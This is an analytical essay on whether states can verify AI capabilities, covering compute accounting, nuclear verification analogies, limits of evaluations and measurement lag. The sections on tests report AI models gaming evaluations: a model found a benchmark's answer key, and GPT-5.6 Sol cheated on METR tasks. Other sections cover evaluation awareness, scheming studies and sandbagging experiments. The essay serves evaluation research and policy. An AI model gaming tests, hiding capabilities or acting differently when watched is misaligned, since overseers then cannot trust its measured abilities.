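# Verifying AI capabilities between countries, and why measurement may come too late for policy

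## What states would need to know, and what verification means

Verification between states means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreed rule. Governments have done this for decades with nuclear weapons, missiles and chemical plants. Since about 2023, a small number of researchers have been studying whether governments could also do it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They are mostly concerned with general-purpose systems, which can write software or help with laboratory work but might also help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

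Two rival governments may both regard some AI as too dangerous to build, or to release without precautions, and each might accept a limit if it could tell that the other was keeping it. Otherwise, holding back is risky, because a state that restrains itself alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from its rival's systems (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to defect.

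Verification can deter cheating even when it is far from perfect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a race between them is worth 1, and racing while the other holds back is worth 4. Without verification, racing in secret beats restraint, 4 to 3. Now suppose the other side has a probability *p* of detecting the breach early enough to restart its own programme, which turns the outcome into an ordinary race. The cheating side can then expect 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, which is less than 3 once *p* exceeds one third. The required probability rises with the value of racing alone. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, allows that a large enough lead in AI might prove durable and decisive, in which case the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, *p* has to exceed 7/9, about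 78%, before cheating becomes worse than restraint.

### Three questions that need different evidence

"Knowing what AI can do" covers at least three questions: what a government's own systems can do, what a rival's systems can do, and whether the rival is keeping the rule that both accepted. A government can have a good answer to one of these while knowing little about the others.

A government can in principle get access to its own country's AI systems, their developers and the developers' records, but it will still find it hard to determine what the systems can do. Capability here means what a system can do under the best conditions someone could give it, whether or not anyone has seen it do so, and this cannot be measured directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their most advanced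 models, because the techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable. Developers rely on tests instead, which also have limits.

States lose most of that access when the systems belong to a rival. Analysts can test the products that the rival sells to the public, but Baker and colleagues note that this misses systems the rival uses only in secret, as well as dishonest developers who recognise the tester and serve a tamer version. For the rest, analysts have to rely on intelligence work.

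Checking whether a rival keeps a rule is a narrower task than finding out what its systems can do, and sometimes an easier one. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written in 2011 about American and Russian missile treaties, distinguishes the information a state wants for intelligence from the information it needs to judge compliance. Checking a cap on missile launchers requires a count of launchers, but not knowledge of the missiles' accuracy, which matters a great deal to a defence ministry. Similarly, a state could be satisfied that a rival had declared every large AI project and still not know what the resulting models could do.

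People also make the opposite mistake and treat evidence of a capability as evidence of a breach. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an essay on who should judge compliance with arms treaties, Ifft warns against using the word "capability" loosely. He writes that a report that a country has the capability to make biological weapons sounds alarming until one recalls that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has it too.

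### Chips, computing and weights

What outsiders could observe depends on how developers make AI systems. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which start as random values. During training, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data in small pieces called tokens (a token of text is a word or part of one), measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a usable model. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

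Both activities use compute, the field's word for processing. One measure of it is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, and inference takes about two per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. A model with 400 billion weights and 14 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

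6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If one specialised AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for a high-end chip of the mid-2020s, ten thousand of them would need about 97 days. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw 15 megawatts throughout, as much as a small town. This is a modest example, since Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and add that by early 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

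All this produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary storage drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit network line in about eleven minutes. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can run it on a couple of servers. Serving millions of users would still take many chips, but a state that wanted a few copies for its own intelligence service would not need that many.

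This contrast is why most proposals for checking AI begin with hardware. Data and algorithms are as easy to copy as weights, but chips are physical objects. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, large collections of chips are detectable, a supplier can withhold them, an inspector can count them, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Concealment is still possible, and Harack and colleagues plan for a world in which developers can spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. An outsider who finds a data centre, the warehouse-like building that houses the chips, still has to learn what the chips are doing.

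Developers also keep working on a model after the first long training run ends. They train it further on selected examples or by trial and error, connect it to software tools, and let it use more computing on each question. Daley points out that extra computing at the inference stage can add new capabilities without a new training run. So the 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations used to make the model in the example give only a rough idea of what someone could later get it to do.

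### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and trust

In arms control, as Ifft explains, monitoring means gathering data relevant to an obligation, while verification means judging, at the political level, whether a party is meeting it. In everyday usage, and in most writing about AI, "verification" covers both. Harack and colleagues, for instance, use the term for any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. This wider sense does no harm as long as readers remember that it includes both technical monitoring and a political judgment.

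A case shows where they divide. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. A declaration is a party's own report of its facilities, chips or AI work, which others then check. Let the threshold be 10²⁵ FLOP, and suppose that one side has declared no run at a data centre with the ten thousand chips of the earlier example. Five things then matter, on the Congressional Research Service's account of a verification regime:

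- the treaty language, which says what counts as a run and what the parties must declare;
- monitoring, which here yields power readings showing the site at full load for 97 days;
- analysis, which turns those readings into an estimate that the site could have performed up to 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to break the rule, though serving ordinary customers might produce a similar load;
- evaluation, in which political leaders decide whether this amounts to a violation and how much it matters;
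- resolution, in which they ask for an explanation, adjust their own forces or, at the extreme, leave the treaty.

According to Ifft, inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because deciding whether a violation occurred may require information from other sources, and partly to keep their visits from becoming confrontations.

Enforcement, which means penalising or stopping a violator, comes after verification and can fail even when verification succeeds. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. When Ifft wrote his essay, about two years later judging by its internal references, neither body had acted. Some devices would combine verification and enforcement, such as a chip that detects and blocks forbidden computations.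 In most cases, though, a government that has caught a rival cheating still has to decide how to respond.

Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, which draws on the experience of former nuclear negotiators, that states verify because they do not trust each other, and that successful verification may in time build some trust. The proverb "trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan made famous, suggests the opposite order. States seek "sufficient confidence" rather than certainty, and no laboratory can define for them how much is sufficient. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven, and the complete ban failed. Daley treats both figures as political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable.

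Inspectors can prove that a secret data centre exists by finding it, but they can't prove that none exists, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Verification therefore needs separate checks of whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing relevant. Baker and colleagues divide AI verification in the same way, into confirming that declared uses of computing obey the rules and confirming that no undeclared large-scale uses exist.

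### Safeguards and arms control

Writers on AI often borrow from nuclear history without saying which of two different systems they mean. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay Panda (2026) wrote with James McKeon for people who work on AI, distinguishes the two by who checks what.

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes inside a state to confirm that they are civilian, and aims to detect in good time any diversion of significant amounts of material that could go into a weapon. In arms control, states check each other. They agree on a limit, such as a maximum number of missiles or a ban on certain tests, and each judges whether the other's observed behaviour fits it. The methods range from highly intrusive inspection to purely remote sensing.

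Proposals for verifying AI draw on both nuclear safeguards and arms control treaties. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec reviews 24 tools the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes and considers which could apply to AI. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests having inspectors visit data centres and count chips, perhaps under an arrangement like START, the missile treaty between Washington and Moscow.

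The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards agreements from states that have no nuclear weapons, so the IAEA's long record of access to civilian plants is weak evidence that two leading powers would open their most valuable facilities to each other. Safeguards, as Mayhew and colleagues describe them, put great weight on whether a state's declaration is complete and allow considerable intrusion to check it. Arms control has mostly dealt with declared weapons, and it protects military secrets more closely.

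An agreement between Washington and Beijing on large training runs would be arms control in form, but its subject looks more like that of nuclear safeguards, because one data centre may serve commercial customers, permitted research and a military programme, and a hidden one could defeat the purpose of the deal. Verification would need to be as complete as it is under safeguards, between parties as secretive as nuclear rivals. Neither nuclear arms control nor safeguards has had to provide quite that combination. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, even where technology was also a limit, and they expect the same for AI.

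### Late warnings and measurable rules

Any government trying to verify AI capabilities faces a measurement lag, the delay between when a system first has a dangerous capability and when the government acts on a measurement of it. Someone has to think of the right test, run it well, report the result and persuade officials that it matters. If the developer has released the model by then, or a thief has copied the weights, even an accurate test may come too late for the policy it was meant to inform.

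The other difficulty is that a check on another state needs something to measure. Inspectors could not confirm that a state had kept a promise not to build "dangerously capable AI", but a ban on training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations without declaring it would give them chips to count and power to meter. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to rules that the parties can state as measurable properties of models, data and code, and they concede that someone must still show separately that such a rule reduces the danger. It may not, because if developers learn to get the same capability from half the computing, a state can stay below the threshold and still build what the rule was meant to prevent. Daley therefore describes training compute as a workable warning sign, not a measure of capability.

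Even when a rule is measurable, violations have to be detected in time. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it is confident of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. For the model in the example above, outsiders would have about 97 days to notice ten thousand chips at work. Once the run ends, the weights can be in a second country within an hour. The other side could still find out what had happened after that, but it would be too late to prevent it.

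## What a capability test shows and what it leaves open

Governments and developers learn what an AI system can do mainly by testing it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do, such as exam questions, programming tasks or a practice network to break into. The result applies only to the combination of model, software, instructions and budget that was tested, but a government usually wants to know what the model could do for anyone, including people who would try harder than the testers did.

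### Capability, performance and propensity

Observed performance is a system's score on one test under one set of conditions, and it may be well below the system's capability. Propensity is how the system tends to behave. Suppose a model could write a working computer virus but refuses nearly everyone who asks for one. It has the capability but also a propensity to refuse, so it will score near zero on a test that simply asks for viruses. A thief who copied the weights and trained the refusals away would be able to get working viruses from it.

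Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored by a fixed method, measure average performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that for the most advanced systems the pressing question is the most they can do, and that benchmarks can overestimate or underestimate this ability. Scores are too high when the tasks are neatly defined, resemble the ones developers train on and leave out the complications of real work. They are too low when an agent, a model that carries out a task step by step with software tools, fails because of a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server that a person could deal with in a minute.

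### Why a pass proves more than a failure

Passing and failing a test carry different weight because of how capability is defined. Write S(*e*) for a model's score in a set-up *e*, where *e* covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing that the tester provides. Then:

1. The model's capability C is the highest value of S(*e*) over every possible set-up.
2. Testers can try only some set-ups, so their best score is at most C.
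3. If their best score reaches a danger level T, then C is at least T, and the test has proved the capability.
4. If it falls short of T, C may still lie above T, because a set-up that nobody tried might have scored higher.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, attribute the problem in the fourth step to evaluators having no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) described it as widely accepted that tests establish only a lower bound on capability.

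The third step holds only if the model passed the test in the way its designers intended. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026 involving its model Claude Opus 4.6. While working through BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, the model inferred from the form of the questions that it was probably facing a benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Its correct answers showed considerable skill, but they did not establish the skill that BrowseComp is meant to measure. Even a model that passes as intended may not do as well on other work. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but the tasks real attackers face do not come from it.

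A model may also fail a test because testers made too few attempts, even within a single set-up. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. Testers can settle this doubt by running more attempts, but they still won't know how the model performs in set-ups they haven't tried.

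Testing cannot confirm a promise that "no model can do X", however many attempts fail, because the promise covers every model in every set-up, including techniques that nobody has invented yet. A single success would refute it. Testers can support a narrower statement, that a particular model did not do X in the set-ups they tried with a given amount of effort.

### What changes a score without a new model

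Elicitation, or drawing out a system's full capability, can greatly change its test score. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless at this task.

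Testers can also let a model work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect using a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the most advanced models could complete narrow hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability when they had 2.5 million tokens per task. Giving them 20 times as many tokens (50 million) lengthened the horizon sevenfold, to about 14 hours.

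Longer tasks need more computing, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. On one practice network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which it describes as ten to a thousand times the usual default.

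Extra computing doesn't help on every task. AISI found that every model's score levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and that the gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running its code. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit than one that was still rising when the budget ran out. But that limit applies to one kind of scaffolding, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows how much changing the scaffolding can add.

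### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number a human player needs. The software that runs the test, called the harness, passes each screen to the model, sends its moves back to the game, and determines how much information carries over from one move to the next.

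OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed how much memory affects a model's score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. When OpenAI let its GPT-5.6 Sol model keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in the higher figure.

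ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then found an even larger gap with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike and carries forward only the notes the model itself writes. Its best score was 99.9% on a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points above its best on the Standard one.

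Both figures are correct, but the 62.7% allows a fair comparison between developers, while the 99.9% comes closer to capability because it reflects better conditions. Mixing the two kinds of score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol on that harness, but the mixed comparison suggested nearly thirteen times.

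### METR's three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the scoring rule alone changed the result of a capability test by more than a factor of twenty. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, set out to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model could complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

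The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and it got three different results depending on how it treated those attempts:

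- Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The rule for counting cheating can change a test's result substantially. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take a person about 12 hours each, and a model solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester drops those tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% horizon is therefore below 12 hours under the first rule and above 12 hours under the other two.

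Under any of the rules, we still don't know whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. It may have cheated because it had no other way to succeed, or only because cheating was easier, so its propensity to cheat interfered with measuring its capability. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

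METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be sound, but METR based it mostly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on the test it had set out to run.

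### The evaluation gap and tests that models can detect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in the world. Some benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Multiple-choice questions, for example, can let a model find the answer by a shortcut. Testers also cannot foresee every use. In one experiment the report cites, tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

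Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term need not imply consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that signs of a test have become one of the inputs that shape a model's behaviour.

Several results from 2026 suggest that the ability is widespread:

- Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models, as Vishwarupe and colleagues report, and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive coding. In real conversations the figure was under 1%.
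- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and ordinary prompts in all six models it examined. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment, because the model remarked so often that it might be in a test.
- *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and leading commercial models also did well above chance.

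These studies measure somewhat different things. A model that can sort transcripts when asked may not notice a test unprompted, and a model that does notice may not change its behavior.

The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from earlier joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained models not to scheme, or pursue goals covertly. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' account, the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and fell when they added reasoning about being in a test. So part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

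A test setting that suppresses a behavior can make a result falsely reassuring. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the acceptable limit in ordinary use is 10%. If the test setting lowers the scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. The test still shows that the model *can* scheme, but the claim that it rarely does so is wrong.

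One remedy would be a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* points out that a model has to respond in the same way to two situations it cannot tell apart, so it could not save its good behaviour for the test. But as with other capabilities, testers can prove that a model tells two situations apart if it responds to them differently, while identical responses don't rule that out.

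### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging means deliberately suppressing a capability during an evaluation. AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, and Bengio and colleagues say researchers have observed it in experiments. A developer could also train a model to do it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports how well testers could detect models that deliberately underperform. One team at AISI prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team, which did not know which two, had up to 160 person-hours to find them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging.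 After up to 80 more person-hours, with permission to train the models further, the team classified two of the five correctly.

More encouragingly, the same study found that training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The second team did not have time to try this on every test, but the later analysis suggests it would probably have caught both models if it had. However, some honest models also improved after the training, so a jump in the score does not prove concealment. The sample was also small, and every sandbagging model had been directly trained to sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance might be harder to restore in models that underperform for reasons of their own.

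Another idea comes from clinical psychology, where examiners detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by luck, and suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models and found that models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the telltale low scores did not appear. A more skilful sandbagger could also avoid such a score by getting a plausible number of questions right.

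### How far better testing narrows the doubt

Defenders of evaluations can reply that nobody needs absolute proof, and Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this argument for misuse by people. Testers only have to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out what a model can do, even if they don't find everything. They can probably outperform amateurs, especially if they have versions of the model without its safety training, but they may not outperform the specialists of a well-funded state. If the weights leak, attackers have essentially the same means as the testers.

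Strong elicitation removes some very large errors. In the cases above, it multiplied the measured result by about three (GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle games), seven (AISI's hacking tasks) and fourteen (GPT-4 Turbo's first attempts). These examples are striking rather than representative, but they give an idea of how far a careless test can fall short. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

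Access to a model's internals has helped less so far than the ability to train it. In the sandbagging game, tools that read internal activity did better than transcripts alone, but they raised false alarms, and the testers did not trust them enough to rely on them. Training worked well, but it needs a correct answer to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply one for a kind of attack no human has discovered.

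Safety margins trigger action before a capability reaches the dangerous level, but they protect only against measurement errors smaller than the margin. Suppose a government regards a hacking horizon of 8 hours as dangerous and sets its alarm at 4 hours. AISI's estimate of about 2 hours at the small budget would not trigger the alarm, even though its estimate at the larger budget was about 14 hours. Margins also depend on weaker warning signs appearing before the dangerous capability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no guarantee that they will.

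Several independent testers are better than one, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three testers has a 30% chance of missing a capability, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if revealing the capability requires a technique that none of them knows, all three will miss it. The number of possible testers is growing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Testers' independence is limited, since they mostly depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal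 oversight.

A failed test is therefore much more informative when the tasks have known answers, the budget is large and the tester can train the model, but it does not give the probability that a hidden capability remains. Taylor and colleagues decline to give even a detection rate for their own methods, because they had only ten models (including a trial round) and one team of testers.

### When the developer is a rival state

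A rival state is unlikely to hand over its weights, so the methods that work best would be unavailable unless both sides could agree on some form of confidential testing. The state could also give testers a less capable version of its model, a risk that Baker and colleagues raise. Taylor and colleagues' game is closer to this situation than most research on sandbagging, because the team that built the models was trying to fool the testers.

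A state that had promised to stay below some level of capability would have a reason to look weaker than it is, so a failed test would be much weaker evidence that its model lacks a capability. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks a rival's model is equally likely to have a dangerous capability or lack it, and that a test would detect the capability 80% of the time if it were there. If the model fails the test and nothing was concealed, the probability that it has the capability drops from 50% to about 17%. If concealment cuts the test's detection rate to 20%, the probability drops only to 44%.

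Other states may want to look stronger, to deter an opponent or to attract customers and investment. They could report results from enormous computing budgets, train a model on the test questions, or have people secretly help it, so their successes are suspect. Exaggeration is easier to address than concealment, because a tester can set new tasks and supervise the attempt. A state that wants others to believe in its strength has a reason to cooperate with such a test, while a state hiding its strength can refuse it or let its model fail.

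A government may also want to look weak to its treaty partner and strong to its customers. That is difficult to keep up, because outsiders can test any product it sells abroad. If they find capabilities that the official test missed, the official result was wrong.

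## Why test results reach governments late

AI systems keep improving while people prepare a test, run it and argue about what it means. The measurement lag, from a system's first having a capability to a government's acting on a measurement of it, has six stages:

- building the test, which includes thinking of the danger in the first place;
- getting access to the system;
- running the test and checking the results;
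- publishing them, or at least passing them to officials;
- deciding what to do;
- putting a rule or some other measure into force.

A government can complete some of these steps before the capability exists. A test that is ready when a new model arrives does not add to the lag, nor does a law that already covers the model.

### How long the stages take

Building a test can take far longer than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network and its hardest hacking test so far. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. Testers can't yet hand much of the building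 work to AI. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Testers' access to models depends largely on developers' goodwill. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with five large developers, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that the framework President Trump created by executive order in June 2026 is also voluntary. Even testers with early access may receive a version that the developer soon improves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes how the institute received a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview after it had reported on an earlier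 one. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the practice networks AISI had at the time.

Running a large test takes METR at least one to two weeks. In theory the roughly 1,000 attempts need only a day, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating. METR also lacks the staff to test every model. In early September 2026 its public list still had no figure for GPT-5.5, which AISI had written about in May.

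### How much a system can improve during the lag

Suppose some measured quantity doubles every *D* months. After *D* months it is twice as large, after 2*D* months four times as large, and after a lag of *L* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Two values of *D* come from measurements of the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the pace might have quickened since 2024. AISI calculated from METR's later data that the horizon for 80% success had doubled about every four months since late 2024, including Mythos Preview. During a 12-month lag, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 at the slower pace and 2^(12/4) = 8 at the faster one.

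| Lag | Growth if *D* = 7 months | Growth if *D* = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

The lag can easily reach 12 months. This would happen if a government needed five months to build a test, one to get access, half a month to run the test, one and a half to publish the results, two to decide what to do and two to bring a measure into force. Building the test and arranging access beforehand would cut the lag to six months. At the faster pace, the horizon would grow 2.8 times in those six months, compared with 8 times in 12 months.

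Past results fit these figures loosely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That 18-fold rise in 14 months is faster than either value of *D* would predict. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true rise could have been from about 8-fold to 99-fold. At a four-month doubling time, METR's interval covers about 15 months of progress.

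### What a time horizon does and does not mean

A horizon of eight hours refers to the time a skilled person would need for a task, not how long a model works alone. According to METR, models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The skilled person is also new to the project, so an employee who knows the software might need much less time.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An official therefore can't tell from the horizon whether a model can carry out a particular kind of attack.

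METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them. For instance, they involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that models do worse on messier work.

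An eightfold rise in the horizon also does not imply an eightfold rise in ability or danger. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The formula gives the growth of the measured quantity, and linking that growth to harm requires separate evidence.

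### How quickly tests become too easy

A test is useful for tracking progress only while the best models still fail part of it. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was designed to stay hard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its 50 problems can take experts weeks. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

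The benchmark had lasted 14 months. The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected faulty problems in June 2026 and reduced the set to 43, but corrections alone can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a harder test by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

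Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer, so when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update with much longer tasks came out on 20 November, so for six months METR's suite could not reliably rank the most capable models. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

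If a test takes *B* months to build and should stay useful for *U* months after that, and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the test's hardest tasks must be at least 2^((*B*+*U*)/*D*) times as long as those the best models can manage when building starts. Suppose building takes five months, the test should last a year, and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. The hardest tasks must then be about 12 times as long as those today's models can manage. If today's horizon is 12 hours, the hardest tasks would be nearly 150 hours long, and timing one person on one of them would take close to four working weeks. Longer tasks therefore lengthen the building stage, unless the testers rely on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

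### AISI's estimate of the cyber trend

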